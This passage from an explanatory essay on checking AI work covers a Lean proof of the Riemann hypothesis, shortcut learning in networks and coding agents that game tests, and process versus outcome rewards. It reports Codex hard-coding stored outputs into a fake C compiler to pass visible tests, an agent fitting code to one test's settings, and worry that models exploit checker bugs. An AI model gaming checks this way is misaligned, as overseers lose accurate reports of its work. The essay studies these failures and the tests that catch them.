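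A third question is whether the code proves the intended statement. Somewhere in 17 million lines, a programmer or a model could have redefined a familiar symbol, so that the last line looks like the Riemann hypothesis but means something trivial. To rule this out, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Sutherland found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Maier reports that a search also found no "sorry", the word Lean users write to mark a step they have not yet proved.

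The proof could still have exploited a bug in the kernel, so the communities ran several other checkers, written in different programming languages, and all of them accepted it. They certified the proof as correct on 21 November, a day after the release.

### Bugs in the checker

Buzzard had good reason to ask about bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and tripling it and adding one if it is odd, always leads to 1. The logician Lawrence Paulson recounts in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the disproof was wrong but exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which accepted it. An independent checker called nanoda accepted it too. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error of this kind after a kernel had missed it.

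AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and some people worried that a model might find it easier to exploit one than to write the proof it had been asked for. Joachim Breitner, a developer of Lean, had not seen a model do this unless somebody had told it to, but he responded to the worry by building con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness (*Riemann con leche*, Breitner 2026). The checker interprets every expression in a Lean proof as a set and so translates the whole proof into set theory, where a false statement has no valid interpretation.

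Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its soundness under Breitner's close supervision. He also lists what the proof leaves open. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked it. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program might also contain bugs, so Breitner made a second version in Rust and proved that it follows the same procedure.

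So the Riemann proof still has to be taken partly on trust, as any proof does. But a false proof would have had to get past the official kernel, the independent checkers and two programs that have been proved never to accept a false statement. A human referee can't provide a comparable check. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, sent a journal a long proof about magic squares. The referee doubted it but hadn't looked for an error, and advised him to put it into Lean. When he did, he found that his last step depended on a claim he had never proved.

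The check applies only to the Lean code, even when the code comes with a written proof in English. An AI model that translates a written proof into Lean may replace a faulty argument with a sound one without saying so. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's announced result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. Anyone who read the written proof and saw that Lean had accepted the code could believe an argument that no machine had checked.

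### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The Lean proof was far longer than it needed to be. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code, while the rest built the tools it needed, many of them established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Volunteers first tried to shrink the proof automatically, but deleting code that the theorem never used would have removed about 8% at most, and the trimmed version never compiled. Most of the excess was in roundabout proofs of results that the argument did use.

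On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a complete rewrite he had made with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one has about 300,000. The compact edition compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the compact edition the next day. It proves the same five theorems (the hypothesis itself and four statements of its extension to related functions), and six kernels accepted it.

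Alpöge was frank about the waste, writing "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". In his note, he put a written version at more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke. The true figure was about 60,000. He explained that because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, he had worked from the Lean code to make the document as long as possible.

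Lean gave the same verdict on the bloated proof and on one more than 200 times shorter. That difference in length shouldn't matter to someone who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true. But because the verdict doesn't depend on how good the ideas in a proof are, it can't help a judge who wants to know how intelligently Claude worked.

Readable accounts have begun to appear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the proof. The hard part is establishing an upper limit on certain weighted sums over prime numbers. If zeta had a zero to the right of the critical line, those sums would exceed the limit, so no such zero exists. A symmetry of zeta then rules out zeros to the left.

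Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper limit, which it reduces to 13 further hypotheses that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), dated 2 December, gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves the main arithmetic bound unproved. On 1 December, mathematicians packed a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. With these accounts, readers can follow how the proof fits together, but they still have to go to the Lean code for its hardest step.

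### Whether a proof has to explain

Some philosophers and mathematicians think that a proof nobody understands misses the point of proving a theorem. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians traditionally had to grasp the ideas that made a theorem true in order to prove it, and could then share those ideas with others. Proofs were also special because readers could, in principle, check every step themselves instead of taking anyone's word for the theorem.

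Anyone with a suitable computer can also check the Lean proof, and more thoroughly than most readers check a paper. But however many kernels they use, they learn only that the steps are valid, whereas De Toffoli and Duede want the reader to see why the theorem is true.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have a similar concern. They say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They therefore require every submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI, so the video tests whether a person understands the result, however they arrived at it.

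Defenders of machine-checked proofs reply that correctness and insight are separate goods, and that correctness is worth having before insight. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, puts reliability first. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". His experience with his own proof may explain why. According to Fukui, the referees spent years on it and were reported to be only "99% certain", because they couldn't check all the computer calculations. Hales settled the matter with a formal proof.

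Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and specialists understood it long before Claude formalised a version in Lean in 2026. Describing that work, Anthropic said that a formal proof should not replace an account that people can follow. The order was reversed for the Riemann hypothesis, where the formal proof came first and people are now working out the explanation.

A readable argument can fail where an unreadable one succeeds. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that people using AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours of the posting.

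Knowing that a theorem is true is useful in itself. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis or its extensions, and those that need only what Alpöge and Claude proved can now drop the assumption. Some mathematicians are waiting to do so. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that its main theorem could be restated without the hypothesis if mathematicians accept the Lean proof, but keeps the conditional wording for now.

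The reply is persuasive about truth. If De Toffoli and Duede reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can grasp, they can say that nobody has fully proved the Riemann hypothesis, but its zeros would still be on the line. Their better point is about what mathematicians lose if they stop once the kernel has accepted a proof. Someone who understands the proof can see which assumptions matter and adapt the idea to another problem. Formal code may even help with this. In *Lean*, a talk from April, de Moura (2026) recalls a team that verified and simplified a difficult theorem of Peter Scholze's without fully understanding the proof. Scholze, who had nearly gone crazy over it, said Lean had helped him work through it.

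### Trusting a system because of its record

For most questions that people ask AI systems, there is no quick, mechanical way to check the answer. A doctor can't confirm a diagnosis with a calculation, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Even in mathematics, proof-checking software can't verify an ordinary written proof, so a person or an AI grader has to read it. Some philosophers argue that in such cases a system's track record can justify trusting it, even if nobody understands its method.

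People who hold this view draw on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. For example, people with good eyesight can know there is a tree outside the window without knowing any optics.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations. They think it is a mistake to base trust in a simulation on transparency, since it performs too many steps for anyone to follow. Instead they list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Its makers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate the results against the world. They can also test whether the results hold up under small changes to the model, look at how well earlier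 simulations of the same kind did, and draw on the judgement of experts in the field.

Neural networks fit this list less well. Scientists write down the equations for a weather simulation, so they can check whether the program solves them correctly, but nobody writes down the rule a network is supposed to follow. Checking a network therefore depends mostly on comparing its answers with the world, which is possible only in cases where somebody already knows the answer.

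Alex John London defends this view with examples from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism remains uncertain. They had evidence that the drugs worked. London thinks that demanding an explanation from an AI system whose accuracy has been carefully established holds it to a standard that much of medicine fails. He also distrusts explanations, because a plausible theory of why a treatment should work can distract people from finding out whether it does.

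London's argument is strong against anyone who would reject an accurate system merely for being opaque, but it depends on the evidence being as good as that from a proper drug trial. Such a trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or an alternative, which stops many irrelevant differences between patients from affecting the result. A test that only counts a model's right answers on old cases lacks this protection. Even a proper trial supports the drug only for patients reasonably like those who took part.

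Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1998) pressed in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. The process behind any belief can be described in many ways, and each description may have a different success rate. Hans's reading of number cards was 98% reliable if the process was "answering while the questioner knows the number", and 8% reliable if it was "answering while nobody does". Before Pfungst, nobody knew that the questioner's knowledge mattered. A reliabilist can say that trust should depend on the success rate under the right description, but finding that description takes some knowledge of the method.

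### One answer and the next

A proof settles one statement for good. If Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mistake it made later would not invalidate the proof. But a correct answer from a model, even a proved one, is weak evidence that its next answer will be correct.

One reason is that a checker can get reliable results out of an unreliable system. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain kind of proof only 1% of the time. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The checker rejects the failures, and the public sees a correct proof. Someone who asked the same model for a single proof and skipped the check would get a bad one 99% of the time.

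OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows the difference on a smaller scale. Only about 45% of them came with any Lean code, according to the Xena post, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, so the checks on other papers in the release didn't catch it.

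A long record of correct answers is better evidence than one success, but it leaves more room for failure than people may expect. A system with a failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of answering 1,000 questions in a row correctly. A perfect score on 1,000 questions therefore can't confidently rule out that rate, which would mean 3,000 wrong answers in a million. A single correct answer rules out almost nothing, since even a system that is wrong 95% of the time has a 5% chance of getting one question right.

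These figures apply to future questions only if those questions resemble the ones in the record. Mitchell, who accepts that opaque systems can be useful, told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things", including where nobody can verify the result. The reason may not matter if a judge can check every answer, as with matrices or Lean proofs, but a judge who plans to stop checking needs to know whether the method will keep working. Hans's long record in the courtyard did not show that he would fail once nobody present knew the answer.

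## How shortcuts pass ordinary tests

More exhibitions would not have exposed Hans, and more tests would not expose any shortcut whose cue is present in every test case. Suppose a judge wants a system to follow rule *f*, but it follows a shortcut *g*. If answers are marked correct when they match those *f* gives, the system's score is the share of test cases on which *f* and *g* agree. If they agree on every case, the system scores 100%, and the judge cannot tell from the marks which rule it followed. Its error rate in use is the share of new cases on which *f* and *g* differ, so a perfect test score is compatible with any error rate in use.

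*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) gives the example of a network that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water, so the network can get most of the pictures right by looking at the background. A network that does this will mislabel a landbird beside a lake as a waterbird.

Some misleading cues reflect real patterns in the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water than other birds do, so even a random sample of waterbird pictures would mostly have water in the background. Other cues come from how people collected the data, as when every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature, which more careful collection would remove. Whether a cue is misleading also depends on the task. Someone sorting the pictures by habitat would want the network to use the background and ignore the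 bird. The pictures and labels might be almost the same for both tasks, so they can't show which rule the person had in mind.

According to Steinmann and colleagues, networks learn shortcuts partly because they receive pictures and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Training also tends to find whichever rule is easier to learn, and a background of blue water is simpler than the shape of a foot.

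Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to tell whether a small red square was dark or bright. In 98% of their 1,000 pictures, the background had the opposite brightness to the square. A rule based only on the background would be right 98% of the time on such pictures, but only 50% if all four combinations of square and background brightness were equally common. The network scored 97.5% on 200 pictures from the original mixture that it had not trained on, and 51.1% on 1,600 pictures with equal numbers of each combination.

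If a system passes *n* random cases without a failure, a judge can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 passes. This is because a system that fails on a share *p* of cases will pass *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

The limit on the failure rate holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test. A network that looked only at the background would have about a 13% chance of getting 100 of the original pictures right in a row. The judge would then put its failure rate below 3%. That would be correct for further pictures from the same mixture, but the network would fail on half of the balanced pictures.

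### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Sometimes the answers in the test are misleading. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those patients to hospital and send the others home with antibiotics. They compared several kinds of model on past patients' records, and neural networks were the most accurate. Verma and Gill (2021) report scores of 0.86 for a neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The score is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so guessing would give 0.5.

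Another method produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

The records did show this. The computer scientist Rich Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, explains that doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. As a result, fewer of them died. A hospital that trusted the model would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate down.

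The doctors needed to know how likely a patient was to die if sent home. The records showed how often patients had died after whatever treatment they received. For asthmatics, the two were very different. But the researchers tested their models on patients from the same records, so a model scored better if it rated asthmatics as low-risk. Adding more patients wouldn't have helped, and neither would using records from another hospital if the doctors there also took special care of asthmatics.

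The researchers decided the neural network was too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. Its weights were readable, so they could easily adjust the one for asthma. They had discovered the rule because a second, less accurate model happened to contain it in a readable form.

Years later, a newer kind of readable model showed the same pattern for patients with chest pain and for those with heart disease. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana said he believed the neural network had learned these patterns in the 1990s too. Nobody had known, because the older method had produced no rules about either condition. Correcting the network for asthma alone would have left two similar faults in place.

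### Medical images

Hospitals use different equipment and see different kinds of patients, so a medical image often contains clues about where it came from. Delzer and Bender describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markers that differed between hospitals, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Other networks seemed to detect cancer but relied on the stain that a particular laboratory used on its tissue samples.

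Delzer and Bender recreated the second fault on purpose. They took microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals, one whose images were slightly pinker and one whose images were slightly more purple. In their training set, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The network scored 99% on new images with the same mixture, but 55.3% when each hospital supplied equal numbers of healthy and cancerous samples.

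Few real collections are as lopsided as that, but Delzer and Bender also used an unaltered one, with 1,507 images of ovarian follicles. The task is to tell whether each follicle has started to grow. The proper criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles are usually bigger too. The network got 84.5% of the test images right. When Delzer and Bender divided the test images into four groups by stage and size, it got only 48.1% right in the worst group, no better than guessing.

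Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 173 papers on shortcuts in medical imaging and analysed 37 of them in detail. They concluded that most machine-learning studies in the field neither test for shortcuts nor report any. A reader who sees a high accuracy figure in such a study therefore usually can't tell whether the model relies on a shortcut, though the finding doesn't show that most models do.

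### Visual puzzles

Shortcuts also turn up in tests designed to measure reasoning. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 did better than people on the original puzzles, and some researchers took this as a sign of humanlike abstract reasoning.

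In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, asked three models for both their answers and their rules on 480 puzzles from ConceptARC. This collection is simpler than ARC and focuses on concepts such as "inside and outside". As is usual with ARC, the models received each grid as a table of digits, with one digit for each colour.

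In one puzzle, digits stood for colours, and the solver had to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the digits that appear least often, putting them in order, and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer. But the numbering was arbitrary, and with a different numbering the same rule could have picked the wrong colour.

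With access to programming tools, o3 got 75.6% of the puzzles right, slightly more than the 73% for people. About 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern. The figure was about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people.

The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models, because people saw coloured pictures and couldn't have used the digits. Beger and colleagues also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. When the team ran part of the test three times, only a little over half of the models' rules fell into the same category every time. A model may not have used the rule it stated, although the stated rule matched its answer in over 90% of the cases that the team checked.

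Scores can also make a model look worse than it is. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the puzzles as pictures instead of digits, it stated the intended rule for 40% of them but got only 29.2% of the answers right. It often understood the puzzle but failed to draw the correct grid.

A puzzle with one test grid gives a bad rule only one chance to fail. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that generates many grids for the same rule, and tested models on 1,600 new puzzles with ten grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the individual grids right, but no model got all ten right on more than 24% of the puzzles. Qwen must have got more than half of the grids right on the puzzles it did not fully solve, so a test with one grid would often have given it full credit. Some of its failures were probably slips in applying the right rule,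 but the scores can't show whether it solved only some of a puzzle's grids because of such slips or because it used a wrong rule that worked on those grids.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers increasingly rely on automated tests to check the work of AI agents. An agent can usually see some of these tests and rerun them until its program passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with an average of about 60 visible tests per task. It then ran hidden tests, which required nothing new but combined features that the visible tests had checked separately.

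One task was to write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler turns a program's text into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's agent, Codex, compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

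This is a small version of Block's machine. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software directing the run kept the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues found few such deliberate tricks. More often, an agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had added. That is bad engineering rather than cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to cheat on such tests, likewise doesn't count a program as cheating merely because it fails the hidden tests. To count as cheating, the program must copy values from the visible tests or return canned answers.

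*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that, while repairing the date-handling library Carbon, wrote part of its code to suit the settings in one visible test. That code might work for every user or only for those with similar settings, and passing the test doesn't show which.

Many of the best-known scores for coding agents come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A repair counts as correct if it passes tests that the projects' developers wrote. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened those tests and reran 11,041 repairs that had passed the originals. Of these, 2,184, or about one in five, failed the stronger tests. The leading agent fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

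One problem involved passing a database password to another program, which accepted only text. The developers' original test tried only the password "secret". Twenty-five repairs passed this test even though they left out the step that converts the password to text, so they would have failed if the password had been a number. Here, *f* and *g* agree on every password that is already text.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the tests with human judgement. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four developers who maintain three of the projects to review 296 AI-written repairs and 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human repairs. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers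 would reject about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some of these repairs because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but they rejected others for untidy style, so the rejections don't show that half of the repairs were unintelligent solutions. METR also points out that the agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer normally would, and that the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

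The tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write a test to check one specific change, so the test may fail a fix that solves the problem another way. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Better tests

To expose a shortcut, a tester has to find a case in which *f* and *g* differ. One way is to copy a test case and change something that shouldn't affect the answer, or should affect it in a known way. Pfungst did this when he held still until Hans had tapped too many times. A tester could also renumber the colours in an ARC puzzle. Beger and colleagues report preliminary experiments suggesting that models depend on the usual numbering.

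Programmers can check suspicious code in a similar way. The procedure in *TestJack* (2026) starts by listing the numbers and text that appear in both a repair and its tests. A shared 0 is usually a coincidence, but a shared 40-digit code suggests that the repair was written to fit the tests. If the repair seems to treat one test input as a special case, the tester changes that input slightly and checks whether the program still works. Codex's table would fail this check because it has no entry for a program that differs by even one character.

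If a correct solution already exists, a computer can look for differences between it and the AI's solution. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduces PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which an agent's repair behaves differently from the developers' own. Somebody still has to decide whether each difference is a mistake, and the tool can't help with a problem that nobody has solved.

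Keeping test cases secret is a common precaution that works well against memorised answers but does little against a shortcut if the hidden cases come from the same source as the visible ones. Delzer and Bender's networks, for example, scored 97.5% and 99% on pictures they had not trained on. The hidden tests in SpecBench exposed more faults because they combined features that the visible ones tested separately.

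Testing a network on data from a new place can expose a shortcut, because the cue may no longer match the answer there. A network that recognises cancer by a pink tint should do badly at a third hospital where all the images are purple. The test won't expose the shortcut if the cue is equally reliable at the new place, as it would be for asthma. A hospital that tests a network on its own patients learns how well the network will do there, but not which cue it uses or what will happen when the hospital buys a new microscope.

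Zhao and colleagues gave agents the harder tests as well, so that they could learn from their failures, and got mixed results. The difference between the visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for the database, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed for several other programs.

### Training against shortcuts

Other researchers try to change the model instead of the test. Ordinary training reduces the average error, so a network can do very well overall while failing on a small group of unusual cases. In Delzer and Bender's pictures of squares, the exceptions made up only 2% of the training examples.

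Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, aims to reduce a network's average error on whichever group has the largest. The engineer first sorts the training examples by answer and cue. For the birds, this gives four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. Ordinary training reduces the average error over all the examples, so larger groups count for more. Group DRO also updates the network on all the groups, but it steadily increases the weight of those with large errors.

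A large network can get round this by memorising the exceptions. The uncorrected network for the squares got every training picture right, including the few exceptions, but only 1.8% of new pictures in its worst group. Group DRO therefore needs a strong penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual examples.

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods, four of which appear in the table below. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of examples from each group. RR-ClArC looks for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that correlates with the cue, and penalises the network for relying on it. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters pictures just enough to change the network's answer and shows them to a teacher. If the teacher thinks the right answer hasn't changed, CFKD adds the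 altered picture to the training set with its original label.

The scores are averages of a network's accuracy on the four groups in new pictures.

| Method | What the engineer needs in advance | Squares | Tissue from two hospitals | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 51.1% | 55.3% | 72.5% |
| DFR | Group labels for a balanced sample | 52.1% | 63.2% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training and validation pictures | 61.3% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
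| RR-ClArC | Labels for the cue in a representative sample | 79.6% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | A teacher who doesn't use the shortcut | 94.5% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

All four methods helped in these three tests, though unevenly. Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 1.8% to 50.3% for the squares and from 9.2% to 53.9% for the tissue. But in a test with smiling faces, where the cue was a watermark, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%. CFKD came first on six of the nine data sets. On a version of the tissue images with a different imbalance, it left average accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy in the worst group.

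Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard by including only eight training pictures in each of the smallest groups. This affected DFR most. In most of the tests, DFR had 32 pictures to learn from, and the network usually classified all or nearly all of them correctly already, so DFR had almost no mistakes to correct. Its developers recommend using pictures that the network was not trained on, which would probably have improved DFR's results.

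The more serious difficulty, shown in the second column of the table, is that an engineer must know the cue to label the groups. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically from heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that influenced the network. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine data sets, and said that someone who did not already know the cue might have obtained fewer.

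CFKD needs no such labels, but its teacher must already be able to solve the problem without the shortcut. In the experiments, the teacher was a second network that Delzer and Bender trained on balanced pictures. In a hospital, it could be a pathologist. No teacher would exist for a question that no person or trusted model can answer.

Even choosing between the methods requires examples that break the pattern. Delzer and Bender's validation sets had only two pictures in each of the smallest groups, so a network's accuracy on one of those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They found that this made the validation score an unreliable way to choose a method's settings.

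### Newer models

Defenders of outcome checks can reply that testing exposed most of these faults. Researchers who suspected a weakness wrote a better test, and the bad solutions failed it. Yu and colleagues needed no access to the agents' internal workings to reject 2,184 repairs. OpenAI also says that benchmark flaws have recently become easier to detect, partly because models have improved.

Stronger models also seem to rely less on fitting their work to the visible tests. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, weak and strong models did about equally well on the visible tests, but the strong ones did much better on the hidden tests. METR found that successive Claude models made fewer serious mistakes, and that much of the later models' improvement was in code quality. Mondorf and colleagues found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced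 similar internal patterns in their models even when the puzzles looked quite different. This suggests the models had learned something more general than a collection of tricks.

Some of the best-known criticisms concern models that are no longer in use. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles above a certain difficulty. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that this result was wrong and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Every researcher the magazine interviewed agreed that failures in older or smaller models may not occur in the newest ones. This caution also applies to the visual puzzles, because Beger and colleagues tested no models newer than o3 and its contemporaries.

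The evidence supports the claim that newer models take fewer shortcuts, but people are also giving them longer tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that the difference between scores on visible and hidden tests never exceeded 21 percentage points on programs of under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on programs of over 25,000 lines. Even the strongest models did worse on the hidden tests. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, scored more than 40 points lower with every search strategy it used.

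Better tests also require a good idea of what to test. Yu and colleagues could try a password that was not text because they knew what the repair was supposed to do, and Delzer and Bender could balance their pictures because they had chosen the cue. If nobody has thought of the shortcut, a tester can only try as many kinds of case as possible and hope that one exposes it.

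## Judging the written steps of a solution

When a model writes out its working, a judge who doesn't know which cue to remove can read the working instead. This process check can expose a false step even when the answer is right, and it doesn't need a second test case.

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, gives the example of a model asked for 15% of 80. The model proposes to multiply 80 by 0.2, writes that 80 × 0.2 is 12, and answers 12, which is correct. Advani points out that 15% is 0.15, not 0.2. The multiplication is also wrong, because 80 × 0.2 is 16, and the two mistakes cancel out.

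An outcome check would accept this solution, while a process check would reject it at the first step. The mistakes will not always cancel out. If the model used 0.2 again to find 15% of 60 and multiplied correctly, it would answer 12 instead of 9.

### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

The same difference matters in training. Many models learn by reinforcement learning. They attempt a problem many times, and engineers adjust the weights to make the rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an attempt whose two mistakes cancel out is rewarded, and training makes both mistakes more likely.

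Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison, using school word problems. They had one model write 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right final answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. They trained another model to imitate complete solutions that people had written. The two models got similar shares of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with the right final answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's.

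In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model trained on answers calculated correctly that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and gave the correct answer, 12.

The gap between the two models is less certain than it looks from the averages, because raters disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The first model's figure of 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a step counts as a mistake only when both raters objected to it, and rises to 31.7% if one objection is enough. The second model's figure ranges from 4.8% to 18% in the same way.

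A newer experiment found a similar effect, but mainly in a very small model. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) trained models to answer questions about documents. When they rewarded only the answers of a model with 1.7 billion weights, its score on questions that combine facts from several passages rose from 17.7 to 39.1. But the share of its steps that the documents supported fell from 67.7% to 63.6%, according to an AI judge. Adding a reward for supported steps raised that share to 74.6% and slightly improved the answers. In models with four and eight billion weights, rewarding only answers changed the quality of the steps by about two percentage points or less.

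Outcome rewards still have a practical advantage, since the judge doesn't have to understand the solution. For example, engineers can reward a program that designs computer chips for layouts that use little power and space, but to reward each decision they would need an expert who knows which decisions are good. Uesato and colleagues, who give this example, recommend outcome rewards where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process rewards elsewhere.

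### Training a verifier

People can't read every solution a model writes during training, so researchers train a second model, called a verifier or process reward model, to check them. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a correct solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from the mistake onward as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labelled steps from 1,560 solutions, and the verifier learned to predict the labels.

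They then used the verifier to choose among 96 solutions to each new problem. For the model trained to imitate people, this cut the share of correct answers whose solutions contained a wrong step from 11.4% to 3.5%.

A verifier trained only on whether each solution ended in the right answer did almost as well, at 4.4%. Its predictions matched the human judgements of steps 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it was easier for the verifier to learn what a sound step looks like than to work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step is more likely to lead to an answer that people approve of.

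In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used human step labels on a much larger scale, training a verifier on about 800,000 of them, which were expensive to produce. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this verifier improved performance by about 8% compared with one trained on final answers.

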